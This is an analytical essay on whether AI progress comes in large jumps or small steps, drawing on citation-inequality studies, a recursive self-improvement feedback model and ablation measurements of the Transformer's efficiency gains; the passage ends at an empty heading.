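Whether AI behaves like the bomb depends partly on whether incomplete versions can do easier jobs. Suppose one mistake ruins a job, and the left-hand column shows the probability that a system gets each step right.

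| Reliability per step | Success on a 10-step job | Success on a 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A few small improvements can take AI from almost always failing a 100-step job to dependably completing it, but even the least reliable system in the table already completes most 10-step jobs. If short jobs are worth paying for and mistakes are easy to correct, the economic value of AI rises much more smoothly than its success at long jobs, unlike the value of the bomb, which had no equivalent of a short job.

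A partial version also has to compete with whatever people already use. Byrnes argues that a new kind of AI will attract little attention or money until it does something that language models cannot. As language models improve, a successor has to get further before anybody wants it, so its arrival will look more sudden. His critic expected developers to combine an early brain-like system with a language model, which would make it useful sooner. Byrnes doubts this because he thinks the cortex is the secret of human intelligence and that AI researchers already use the brain's other useful tricks.

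Another commenter argued that evolution can only build a brain from innovations that are each useful when they appear, so human-like intelligence should not be all or nothing. The reply was that engineers need not follow evolution's order. People developed the modern steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies its parts one by one will probably have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. This is a good answer for developers who copy the brain, but it is less convincing for those who build step by step and keep whatever already works, as most AI companies do.

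### Advances that speed up research

Feedback was central to Yudkowsky's original case. In 2021 he told Christiano that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann could clearly improve itself explosively. He was less sure about AIs below that level, so weak feedback from today's systems does not contradict him, though it is relevant to whether feedback has already begun to produce unusually large advances.

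Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong the feedback would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research improves the algorithms again. The loop sustains an acceleration if

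(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this term at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate the last term at 6.5. On that estimate, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index.

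For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, which requires about 15% more effort per point, continuously compounded. The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. To reach 15%, Claude would have to make them about 11 times as productive.

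This estimate is rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. They have almost no direct evidence on how much capability adds to research effort. They still expect the effect to be growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. One sign is that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

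Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. That is evidence against an explosion already under way, but it does not rule out weaker feedback. Counting AI's contributions is also inconclusive. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, pointed out that these contributions are difficult to compare with human effort, and that reports are more likely to include successes than failures.

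Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). It fitted several curves to each measure and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If that is right, the acceleration so far is better evidence of a large insight than of AI speeding up AI research.

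Feedback could also produce one large advance and then fade. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that process, the total would only halve. Some processes also have a limit. Code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues consider such "growth spurts" likely because AI helps most where results are easy to check. A spurt could produce a noticeable jump in performance and still end long before an explosion.

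A shortage of chips could also weaken the loop. Many past improvements to language models were scale-dependent, with greater benefits in training runs that used more computation. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping unless computation also grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says this pattern can be part of a plausible argument for or against an explosion driven by software alone, depending on the other assumptions.

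### What should appear in the published record

If most progress in machine learning has come from a few deep insights, later researchers should have used and cited the papers behind them far more than the rest. Citations should be more unequal than in other fields, and a few innovations should account for most of the gains in efficiency. These predictions cover only insights that have already been published. Byrnes's argument concerns an algorithm that nobody has yet discovered, so citations to date are not evidence for or against it.

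Threshold effects can occur whether citations are spread across papers in the usual way or unusually evenly. They should appear as sudden rises in benchmark scores, especially on tasks that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Scores that include partial credit should rise more smoothly.

Feedback would have no unusual effect while it is weak. If it became strong, advances would arrive faster in many areas at once, but citations would not have to become more unequal. A commenter on Hanson's 2018 post similarly argued that ordinary citation counts might show only that AI had not yet reached the level at which self-improvement takes off. The response was that citing AlphaGo Zero as evidence of a new lumpiness means claiming that AI has already passed some threshold. Ordinary citation counts would therefore weaken Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo Zero, but they would barely affect the arguments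 from thresholds and feedback.

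## Whether citations are more unequal in machine learning than elsewhere

Hanson's test, proposed on Overcoming Bias, assumes that larger advances attract more citations and that citations are about equally unequal in every research field, which supplies a baseline. He predicted that citation inequality in machine learning would be close to this baseline. If progress in machine learning were much lumpier than in other fields, the inequality should be clearly higher. He added that people who think only machine learning is lumpy, and only in the five years before 2018, should still be able to find the difference in existing data.

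An ordinary result would still leave open how lumpy research in general is, so the level of the baseline matters too.

### A common curve

Hanson took his baseline from *Science of science* by Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues (2018), a review of quantitative research on how science works. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano had already reported the finding in *Universality of citation distributions* (2008). They studied journal papers from 14 fields, most published in 1999.

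Researchers cite far more in some fields than in others. Papers with 100 citations were about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. To remove this difference, Radicchi and his co-authors divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. An aerospace paper with 20 citations then scores 3.5, and a developmental biology paper with 100 citations scores 2.6.

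After this division, the distributions for all 14 fields fell on nearly the same curve, which was close to a lognormal:

F(x) = 1 / (σx√(2π)) × exp(−(ln x + σ²/2)² / 2σ²)

Here x is a paper's citations divided by the average. Since the average of x is 1 by definition, σ is the only number to estimate. Fitting all the fields together gave a variance, σ², of 1.3, or a σ of about 1.14. The variances for individual fields ran from 1.0 to 1.5, apart from anaesthesiology at 1.8. The only computing category was cybernetics, with 704 papers and a variance that was also 1.3.

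Two formulas turn sigma into measures of inequality. Φ(y) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below y, and z is the point that a fraction p of the curve exceeds:

Gini coefficient = 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1

share of citations going to the top fraction p of papers = Φ(σ − z)

With a sigma of 1.14, the Gini coefficient is 0.58. The top 1% of papers (z = 2.33) receive Φ(1.14 − 2.33), or about 12%, of citations. The top 10% receive about 44% and the bottom half about 13%.

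Whether this counts as lumpy depends on the question. In a field of 10,000 papers, the most cited one would typically receive about 0.4% of all citations, and the effective number of papers would be about 2,700. If citations measured the size of advances, no single paper would put a team far ahead. Hanson's statement that most value comes from many small innovations would also be true, but only just, because the bottom 90% of papers receive 56% of the citations. The top tenth receive the other 44%, so citations are still spread unevenly.

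The lognormal curve also fits papers grouped in other ways. Stringer, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2010), in *Statistical validation of a global model for the distribution of the ultimate number of citations*, tested 2,184 journals and found only 30 whose citations were inconsistent with it. Large multidisciplinary journals were over-represented among the 30, which suggests that the curve fits best when the papers come from one discipline. *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals* grouped papers by university or institute, mixing disciplines, and found a sigma of 1.29, which corresponds to a Gini coefficient of 0.64. The baseline is therefore a range of values, and a difference of 0.05 between two studies could easily come from how they grouped the papers.

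### Fields that depart from the curve

*Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) repeated the analysis with about 750,000 papers from 1999 and ten years of citations for each. A tenth of all papers had more than 2.36 times the average number of citations for their field. If citations relative to the average were distributed the same way in every field, about a tenth of each field's papers would exceed that threshold. The proportion was below 9% or above 11% in 55 of the 184 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. It ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the science of paper and wood. Most fields that were unusual in 1999 had also been unusual in 1994, so the differences were not just noise.

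Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies treated uncited papers. Radicchi and his co-authors left them out and reported that including them made no difference, but Waltman and colleagues found that it made a substantial difference. When Waltman and colleagues also left out uncited papers, only 23 of 176 fields were unusual, compared with 14 expected by chance.

In aerospace engineering, for example, about two thirds of papers had no citations, and 13.3% of all papers passed the mark of 2.36 times the field's average. The cited third averaged about three times as many citations as the field as a whole, so more of them could pass the mark. If their citations had followed the common curve exactly, 12% of all aerospace papers would have passed, which is close to the actual figure.

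The proportion of papers above a fixed threshold is also an awkward measure of lumpiness, because an extremely lumpy field scores low on it. If one paper in a thousand received every citation, only 0.1% of papers would exceed the threshold. If citations follow a lognormal curve, crystallography's 7% fits both a sigma of 0.8, which is quite even, and a sigma of 2.2, which is very uneven. These proportions therefore show that fields differ, but not which are lumpiest.

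Waltman and his co-authors suggested that the differences might be real, with influence concentrated in a few papers in some fields and spread more evenly in others. If so, Hanson's baseline varies more than he thought, but his other premise looks more plausible, because citations reflect differences in how fields progress.

Radicchi and Castellano (2012), in *A Reverse Engineering Approach to the Suppression of Citation Biases*, accepted part of the criticism. They worked out what transformation would make each field's citation counts match those of all fields combined. If dividing by the average were exactly right, multiplying by a constant would be enough. Most fields also needed their counts raised to a power, but that power was close to 1. They concluded that dividing by the average was a very good approximation, though not strictly correct. The distribution of citations in software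 engineering had much the same shape as in genetics, while agronomy did not fit.

They also found that the power for each field changed little between publication years, so a field's own past can serve as a baseline for Hanson's test. A sudden rise in citation inequality within machine learning would be stronger evidence than a steady difference between machine learning and, say, agronomy.

In *Universality of citation distributions: A new understanding*, Golosovsky (2021) tried to explain why the curves are so similar. In his model, an author either finds a paper directly, through a search or a colleague, or copies the citation from another paper's reference list. Direct citations depend on the paper's "fitness", meaning its appeal to readers, and become rarer as it ages. Each citation also puts the paper on one more reference list, where later authors may find it, so early citations lead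 to more citations.

Golosovsky applied the model to physics, economics and mathematics. Fitness had nearly the same lognormal distribution in all three disciplines, but the copying process differed. The scaled curves for physics papers from 1984 agreed for about eight years after publication and then diverged. Later differences may therefore reflect how citations spread more than how good the papers are.

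This seems to be a reason to count citations early, but Waltman and his co-authors found that fields differed much more after three years than after ten. The two results are compatible if uncited papers caused most of the early differences, since many papers have no citations after three years. Golosovsky's own comparison of disciplines used citation counts from six years after publication. The problem remains for Hanson's purposes, because recent papers have had little time to gather citations, and the baseline is least reliable over such short periods.

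### Computer science in 1999

Radicchi's data covered only journals, but computer scientists present much of their best work at conferences. *The skewness of computer science* (Franceschet, 2009) examined 9,140 journal papers and 9,013 conference papers from 1999, counting citations up to August 2009. The Gini coefficient of citations was 0.73 for journal papers and 0.88 for conference papers. The top 7% of journal papers received more than half of all journal citations, while the top 3% of conference papers received more than half of all conference citations.

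These figures look far above 0.58, but they include uncited papers, which made up 21% of the journal sample and 56% of the conference sample. The common curve implies far fewer. *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts* (2011) puts the figure at 2% for a field that averages ten citations per paper. The effect on the Gini coefficient is easy to remove. If a fraction u of papers has no citations, then

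Gini of all papers = u + (1 − u) × Gini of cited papers

Among cited papers alone, the coefficients are about 0.66 for journals and 0.73 for conferences. If the cited papers had followed the common curve exactly, the coefficients for the full samples would still have been 0.67 and 0.82.

Most of the remaining difference is at the very top. Franceschet fitted lognormal curves with a sigma of 1.25 for journals and 1.18 for conferences, both near the common value of 1.14. But both fits failed a statistical test, and the conference curve fitted the most cited papers badly. One conference paper had 2,707 citations, about 7% of the total for all 9,013 conference papers. If the fitted curve were right, only about one in 24,000 samples of this size would contain a paper with that many citations.

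A *power law* described the top papers better. Under a power law, papers become rarer by the same factor each time the citation count doubles, whereas on a lognormal curve the factor keeps growing. The factor was about five for conference papers with at least 26 citations and about seven for journal papers with at least 56. Franceschet noted that an earlier study of papers across science had also found a power law at the top, but it began at 160 citations and covered only 0.8% of papers, compared with 3% or 4% in his computer science samples.

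The effective number of papers is more sensitive to the most cited papers than the Gini coefficient is. It is about 1,100 for the journal papers and about 140 for the conference papers, calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Franceschet reports. These are 15% and 4% of the cited papers in each sample, compared with 27% on the common curve. Removing the most cited conference paper would raise the effective number for conference papers to about 390.

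So in 1999, citations in computer science were distributed much as in other fields across most of the range, but were more unequal among the top papers, where large advances would be. This is some evidence against Hanson's prediction, but it is weak because so much depends on one paper and because Franceschet's samples combined artificial intelligence with theory, hardware and other subjects. Radicchi had divided citations by each field's average, but combining subjects with different averages makes citations more unequal even if each subject follows the common curve. The averages would have to differ by a typical factor of two to raise the Gini coefficient from 0.58 to the journals' 0.66.

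### AI conferences and the years after 2017

In *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied 60,406 papers published between 2014 and 2024 at seven leading conferences on AI and language processing. They calculated the Gini coefficient of citations for each conference in each year, and nearly all fell between 0.6 and 0.8. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, was often among the most unequal. IJCAI, a general AI conference, was consistently the most even, which Ma and colleagues attributed to uniformly low citations. Most of the conferences were most even around 2019 to 2021 and became more unequal afterwards.

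*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger body of work, 7.2 million computer science papers. For each calendar year, it calculates the Gini coefficient of the citations that papers received in that year. The coefficient was flat until 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer. It then rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

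Converting these coefficients into lognormal curves gives a better sense of their size.

| Gini coefficient | Sigma | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% | Effective number, as a share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (common curve) | 1.14 | 12% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.60 (computer science before the rise) | 1.19 | 13% | 46% | 24% |
| 0.69 (computer science at its peak) | 1.44 | 19% | 56% | 13% |
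| 0.80 (upper end for AI conferences) | 1.81 | 30% | 70% | 4% |

The rise from 0.60 to 0.69 implies that the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers increased by almost half and the effective number fell by almost half. Franceschet's data suggest that real distributions have more very highly cited papers than a lognormal, so the true shares at the top may be higher.

Lu and colleagues show citation inequality from 2012, the year the neural network AlexNet brought deep learning to prominence. Inequality did not rise over the next five years, which are almost exactly the years Hanson suggested examining. On this evidence, he was right in 2018 that the early successes of deep learning had not made citations more unequal, at least across computer science as a whole. Inequality rose later, though, and he had said that this kind of change would count against him.

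Factors other than lumpier progress could have contributed to the rise, however. AI grew from 40% of computer science papers in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, so the overall coefficient could have risen even if it stayed constant within AI and within every other subject. Older papers also count again in every year that somebody cites them, so the transformer paper adds to inequality in each year after 2017, although it is only one advance.

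Growth in the number of citations may also have raised the coefficient. Lu and his co-authors included only papers with at least one citation in the year concerned. If no paper received more than one, all the included papers would be equal and the coefficient would be 0, however much the papers differed in importance. As citations become more plentiful, these differences start to show in the citation counts and the coefficient rises. This is unlikely to explain the whole change, because the coefficient was flat before 2017 even though computer science was growing then too.

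Ma and her co-authors found that citations at AI conferences were most evenly distributed from 2019 to 2021, just after citation inequality began rising across computer science. If citations to new AI papers had become much more unequal after 2017, inequality should have risen at these conferences, where most of the important papers appeared. This suggests that some of the rise across computer science came from older landmark papers, or from a widening gap between leading conferences and everything else.

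### What a fair comparison would need

None of these coefficients can be set directly beside another, since the studies counted different things.

| Study | Papers | Uncited papers | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radicchi and colleagues | Journal papers in 14 fields, mostly from 1999 | Left out | 0.58, from the fitted curve |
| Franceschet, journals | Computer science papers from 1999 | Included | 0.73 |
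| Franceschet, conferences | Computer science papers from 1999 | Included | 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues | Papers at seven AI conferences, 2014–2024 | Included | 0.6–0.8 |
| Lu and colleagues | All computer science papers that received a citation in a given year | Left out | 0.60, rising to 0.69 |

Comparing fields is also harder because machine learning relies heavily on preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of formal publication. A paper's citations may be divided between its preprint and its published version. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (Miura and Sakata, 2025) matched categories of preprints with journals of similar subject, age and average citations, and counted citations over five years. Citations were more unequal among preprints than in the matched journals in every category. The Gini coefficient for preprints overall was 0.88, so a high figure for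 machine learning preprints would not by itself be unusual.

Their study also comes closest to the comparison Hanson had in mind, because it applies one method to many fields. In computer science, citations were more unequal among preprints than among papers in the matched journals, even without the paper that introduced the transformer. But this gap was largest in condensed matter physics, followed by astrophysics, general physics and quantitative finance. These results give Hanson some support, although the study compares preprints with journals within each field, not one field with another.

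A proper test would compare machine learning with perhaps twenty other fields, using papers from the same years and the same database. It would merge the versions of each paper, count citations over the same period after publication and treat uncited papers the same way in every field. It would also report the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers, or the effective number, with margins of error, since a single paper can change both. Repeating the calculation for papers from the 1990s and 2000s would show whether the inequality in machine learning has changed over time.

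Part of the data for this test already exists. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and separates machine learning from four neighbouring subfields. Comparable sets of papers are harder to find in other fields. Because leading conferences select their papers, the closest counterpart in most sciences would be a group of selective journals, but journal papers may differ from conference papers in length, purpose and how long people keep citing them.

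### From citations to the size of advances

Even a perfect comparison would measure lumpiness only if citations grow with the size of an advance. Hanson himself noted that they might instead depend on how the advance ranks within its field. The best paper of the year would then receive, say, 1,000 citations whether it was twice or two hundred times as important as the next one. Every field would have the same citation curve, however lumpy its progress, so comparing the curves would not show which fields were lumpier.

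Hanson thought this would be surprising, and said he would want clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields. The returns to invention provide some evidence of this. In the eight samples that Scherer and Harhoff compared, the share of returns going to the top 10% ranged from 48% to 93%. In Radicchi's 14 fields, the share of citations going to the top 10% ranges only from about 39% to 52% on the fitted curves. Profits are a poor measure of the size of an advance, so this does not establish that citations follow ranks, but it makes the idea less far-fetched than Hanson suggested. Golosovsky found that fitness has nearly the same distribution in physics, economics and mathematics. We would expect this if the three disciplines were equally lumpy, but also if citations followed ranks, so it does not settle the question.

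In a milder and more plausible version, citations rise with the size of an advance but less than proportionally. A later paper normally lists an earlier one only once, however heavily it draws on that work. Authors also stop citing the original source once an idea is common knowledge, which Franceschet lists as a citation bias. Suppose citations grow with the square root of size, so that an advance a hundred times as large receives ten times as many citations. The sigma for sizes would then be twice the sigma for citations. On the common curve, the top 1% of papers would account for about 48% of progress instead of 12%.

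Patents suggest that this is possible. According to Golosovsky, an earlier study found a sigma of 1.1 for citations to American patents, while the financial returns in Scherer and Harhoff's data imply sigmas from about 1.2 to 2.8. If the square root applied equally in every field, fields could still be compared, because a field that advanced in larger jumps would still have a higher sigma. But nobody could use the common curve to argue that research in general advances by small steps.

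Through *cumulative advantage*, a paper that already has many citations is more likely to receive another, so early luck can grow into a large difference between papers of equal merit. A simple model starts with thousands of equally good papers and gives each new citation to one of them with a probability proportional to its existing citations plus one. Once the papers have many citations, the Gini coefficient is about 0.5, and the top 1% of papers have about 6% of all citations. Luck alone can therefore produce most of the overall inequality on the common curve, but only about half of the top 1%'s share.

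If luck affects every field equally, it does not bias a comparison between them, but it makes real differences harder to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.8 of the common variance of 1.3 comes from luck and 0.5 from the papers themselves. Doubling the part that comes from the papers would raise the total variance to 1.8, but the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.58 to only 0.66. Inconsistencies between studies could hide a difference of that size.

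Machine learning might also have more cumulative advantage than other fields. Miura and Sakata looked for it in preprints and found that existing citations attracted new ones no more strongly than in journals. But author reputation mattered more, since researchers whose journal papers did well had an even larger advantage over their colleagues in preprints. Citations could therefore be unusually unequal in a field that depends on preprints, because readers use famous names to decide what to read.

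The effect of fashion on citations is harder to separate from the effect of importance. When many researchers move to a new topic, they cite its founding papers, whether or not these contain the most useful ideas. Lu and his co-authors found that more than half of the researchers who changed subfields moved into AI. The keywords in computer science abstracts also became more concentrated after 2017, as their Gini coefficient rose from 0.26 to 0.33. At ACL, the main language processing conference, Ma and her co-authors found that average and median citations both peaked when transformers and chatbots arrived. The rise in the median means that ordinary papers gained too, presumably because they were on a popular topic.

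A paper's share of citations can fall because people abandon its idea or because they use it so routinely that they no longer cite it, so a fall is not enough to identify a fashion. The shares going to the AlexNet and transformer papers both peaked and then fell. Developers have since replaced AlexNet with better networks, but they still build language models on the transformer.

Tools and datasets cause a further problem, because researchers cite what they use. Many papers cite Adam, a standard procedure for adjusting a neural network's connections during training, or ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet made AlexNet possible, so its citations may reflect a real contribution. But if one of two training procedures is 2% faster and everybody chooses it, it could receive 10,000 citations and the other almost none, although the advance was tiny. The size of an advance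 depends on how much worse the next best choice would have been, but citations only measure how many people adopted it.

Machine learning researchers share more software and data than, say, pure mathematicians do, which would tend to make their citations more unequal even if their progress came in no larger jumps. Leaving out papers that mainly present tools, datasets or surveys would reduce this effect. Researchers could then compare citations of the remaining method papers with measurements of how much computation each innovation saved.

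## How much of the efficiency gain came from a few innovations

Researchers can measure the size of an advance in neural network training without relying on citations. They train one network with an innovation and another without it, then compare how much computation each needs to reach the same performance. The ratio is the innovation's *compute-equivalent gain*. If a network needs 100 units of computation without the innovation and 50 with it, the gain is 2x.

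Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its *loss*, or how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In an *ablation*, they test one component of a finished design by removing it, retraining the model and measuring how much more computation the model needs to reach the same loss.

Efficiency gains multiply, so two innovations that each halve the computation should together cut it to a quarter. This section therefore calculates all shares of the total and effective numbers from the logarithms of the gains, which add up. On this scale, an 8x gain counts as three times the size of a 2x gain, because it takes three halvings.

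### The 22,000-fold estimate

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used published results instead of ablations to estimate the total gain. They collected test scores for 231 models and fitted an equation in which loss falls as models grow and train on more text. The equation also allows each parameter (an adjustable connection strength) and each word of training text to become more useful every year. They attributed this yearly improvement to better methods.

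Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate was that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 gave a total gain of about 22,000x. They called this extrapolation naive and noted that they had not directly observed a gain of even 10,000x in their data.

Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's gain at 7.2x, with an interval from 3.3x to 45.7x. The 7.2x estimate is about 20% of the total gain, which is compatible with fairly smooth progress. If the other 80% came from countless tiny improvements, the effective number of advances would be about 26. If the Transformer's gain was 45.7x, that number could still be as high as 7. However, Ho and colleagues warned that their method cannot reliably measure single innovations, and recommended experiments instead.

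Efficiency gains expressed as savings in computation also sound larger than the improvements they represent. In the same analysis, the Transformer lowered the reducible part of the loss by only 4.6%. Developers also used about a million times more computation, so better methods account for less than half of the overall improvement.

### Removing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations had produced the 22,000x efficiency gain. They began with ablations on a tiny Transformer of 3.6 million parameters.

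| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Adjusting connections with AdamW, a version of Adam, instead of the older method SGD | 1.67x |
| Rotary embeddings instead of the original way of marking word order | 1.44x |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17x |
| A simpler form of layer normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09x |
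| Choice of schedule for the learning rate | Under 1.05x |

None of these changes improved efficiency by as much as 2x, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains in the table. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to imitate an early Transformer, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. For the whole path from an older kind of network to a modern Transformer, they measured a gain of 7.9x, compared with a predicted 21.7x.

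They compared this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Components tuned to work together look more valuable when they are removed one at a time. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though. The 1.33x and 7.9x come from curves fitted to many training runs, and individual runs gave 2.7x and 5.9x.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found almost no shortfall when they added layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention (a faster way of running part of the Transformer on a chip) to a model with 50 million parameters. The separate gains multiply to 3.65x, and they measured a combined gain of 3.48x. But in a model with 110 million parameters, the combined gain fell to 1.8x. The gain from layer normalisation alone fell from 1.84x to 1.42x, and the gain from rotary embeddings fell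 from 1.87x to 1.35x. Sanderson and colleagues classified both as equally useful at any scale, which fits poorly with these results. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if the decline continued, small innovations would contribute even less to large models than the ablations imply.

The order in which researchers add components can matter even more. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an AI agent spent about ten weeks redesigning an image recognition network. It tested one change at a time and kept only those that raised accuracy. On the first task, recognizing images in a standard set of small photographs, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first accepted change contributed 21.41 of those 26.92 percentage points, or about four fifths.

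That change added a feedforward sublayer, a standard Transformer component that the starting design lacked. When the agent later removed the sublayer from a much better version of the network, accuracy fell by only 1.07 points. Adding it to the earlier, weaker design had raised accuracy by twenty times as much. An ablation would therefore have made the agent's progress look far more even than the history of its improvements does.

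The four-fifths share also depends on measuring the gain in percentage points. The error rate fell from 30.3% to 8.9% with the first change and eventually to 3.4%. Measured in logarithms, the first change accounts for 56% of that reduction. On a harder task, where the agent started from a better design, the largest accepted change accounted for 0.77 of the 2.03 points of improvement, or 38%. This was one run on one kind of network, but it shows that the first fix to a poor design can look like a major discovery.

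### A gain that grows with computation

The ablations left most of the 22,000x unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their 7.9x by rough published estimates for better training data (3x), better ways of splitting text into pieces (1.6x) and *mixture of experts* (2x), a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The product is about 76x, roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000x.

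They trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes to look for the missing gains in *scale-dependent innovations*, whose benefit changes with the amount of computation. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) were the leading language models before 2017. They process text one piece at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier pieces, whereas a Transformer can process every piece of a training passage at once.

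For each design, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

where C is the computation used in training, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how fast extra computation reduces the rest of the loss. It was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the imitation of an early Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one.

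This small difference in exponents has large consequences. To match an early Transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM needs more computation by a factor of

gain = constant × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ constant × C^0.33

Each tenfold increase in computation roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a loss of 4.4, which takes more computation to reach. Their curves imply a gain of about 77x at the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2017.

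The computation used to train notable models then grew about 4.1-fold a year, or nearly 5,000-fold by 2023. According to the formula, this growth alone would multiply the Transformer's advantage by about 16, to more than 1,200x. A researcher tracking efficiency year by year would see steady progress and might credit it to many new ideas, although much of it came from one idea published in 2017.

This probably explains why Ho and colleagues attributed so little to the Transformer. Their equation gave it a nearly constant advantage and let other methods improve over time. Because computation also grew over time, they may have counted the Transformer's growing advantage as general progress. They did find that efficiency improved much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference mostly disappeared when they divided the period at other years. Although they did not consider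 this strong evidence of an acceleration, it fits the arrival of one large innovation.

More than half of the advantage that a well-balanced Transformer had by 2023 was available as soon as the design appeared, since 77x is about 60% of that advantage on a logarithmic scale. Three years of growth in computation at the usual rate would have given developers the same improvement. Even if everyone had switched from LSTMs on the same day, the largest innovation in modern language modelling would therefore have fallen well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

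A scale-dependent innovation can also look useless in early tests. Sanderson and colleagues tried *sparse attention*, which saves work by comparing each piece of text with only some of the others. It nearly doubled the computation needed in their smaller model but made almost no difference in the larger one. A researcher who could run only the smaller model might have abandoned it.

Computer vision offers weaker evidence of the same kind. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates how long it took for the computation needed to reach a given accuracy to halve. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.67 months for 88%. Progress looks faster at higher accuracy targets, as it would if newer methods helped most at large scale. But a halving time of 0.67 months would mean a 250,000-fold efficiency gain if it continued for a year, so it reflects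 the choice of target more than lasting progress.

### An effective number of about two

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to a typical 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations and reconstructed the total efficiency gain over an LSTM.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352x | 72% |
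| Rebalancing model size and training data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Other innovations, including mixture of experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360x | 100% |

The rebalancing corrected advice from OpenAI researchers, who in 2020 told developers to spend extra computation mainly on larger models. Under their formula, a developer with ten times as much computation would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers who trained a model called Chinchilla found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The 3.7x gain assumes that developers had followed the 2020 advice, but for many models it is unclear whether they had. Ho and colleagues calculated a similar gain of 2x to 4x.

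The Transformer and the rebalancing together make up 88% of the reconstructed total. The effective number of advances is about 1.8, so progress was slightly more concentrated than if two equal discoveries had produced all of it. The main comparison leaves out the benefit of better optimisers, because both the LSTMs and the Transformers used AdamW. Adding the 1.67x optimiser gain from the ablations raises the effective number to 2.0.

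Progress was less concentrated for small models. The effective number for their 76x total is about 3.6, while the 2023 figure rises to only 2.5 when it includes the same estimates for data and text splitting. Gains from the same innovations became more concentrated as developers trained larger models, because one innovation kept gaining value while the others stayed roughly constant.

The measured gain also depends on the starting point. A series of ever-larger Transformers with mixture of experts becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at 2x. Both measurements are correct, but a developer who already uses Transformers needs the second to estimate how much the newer design will help. Relative to an early Transformer with the old balance of model size and data, all the later innovations in the table together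 give a gain of less than 10x.

### How reliable the reconstruction is

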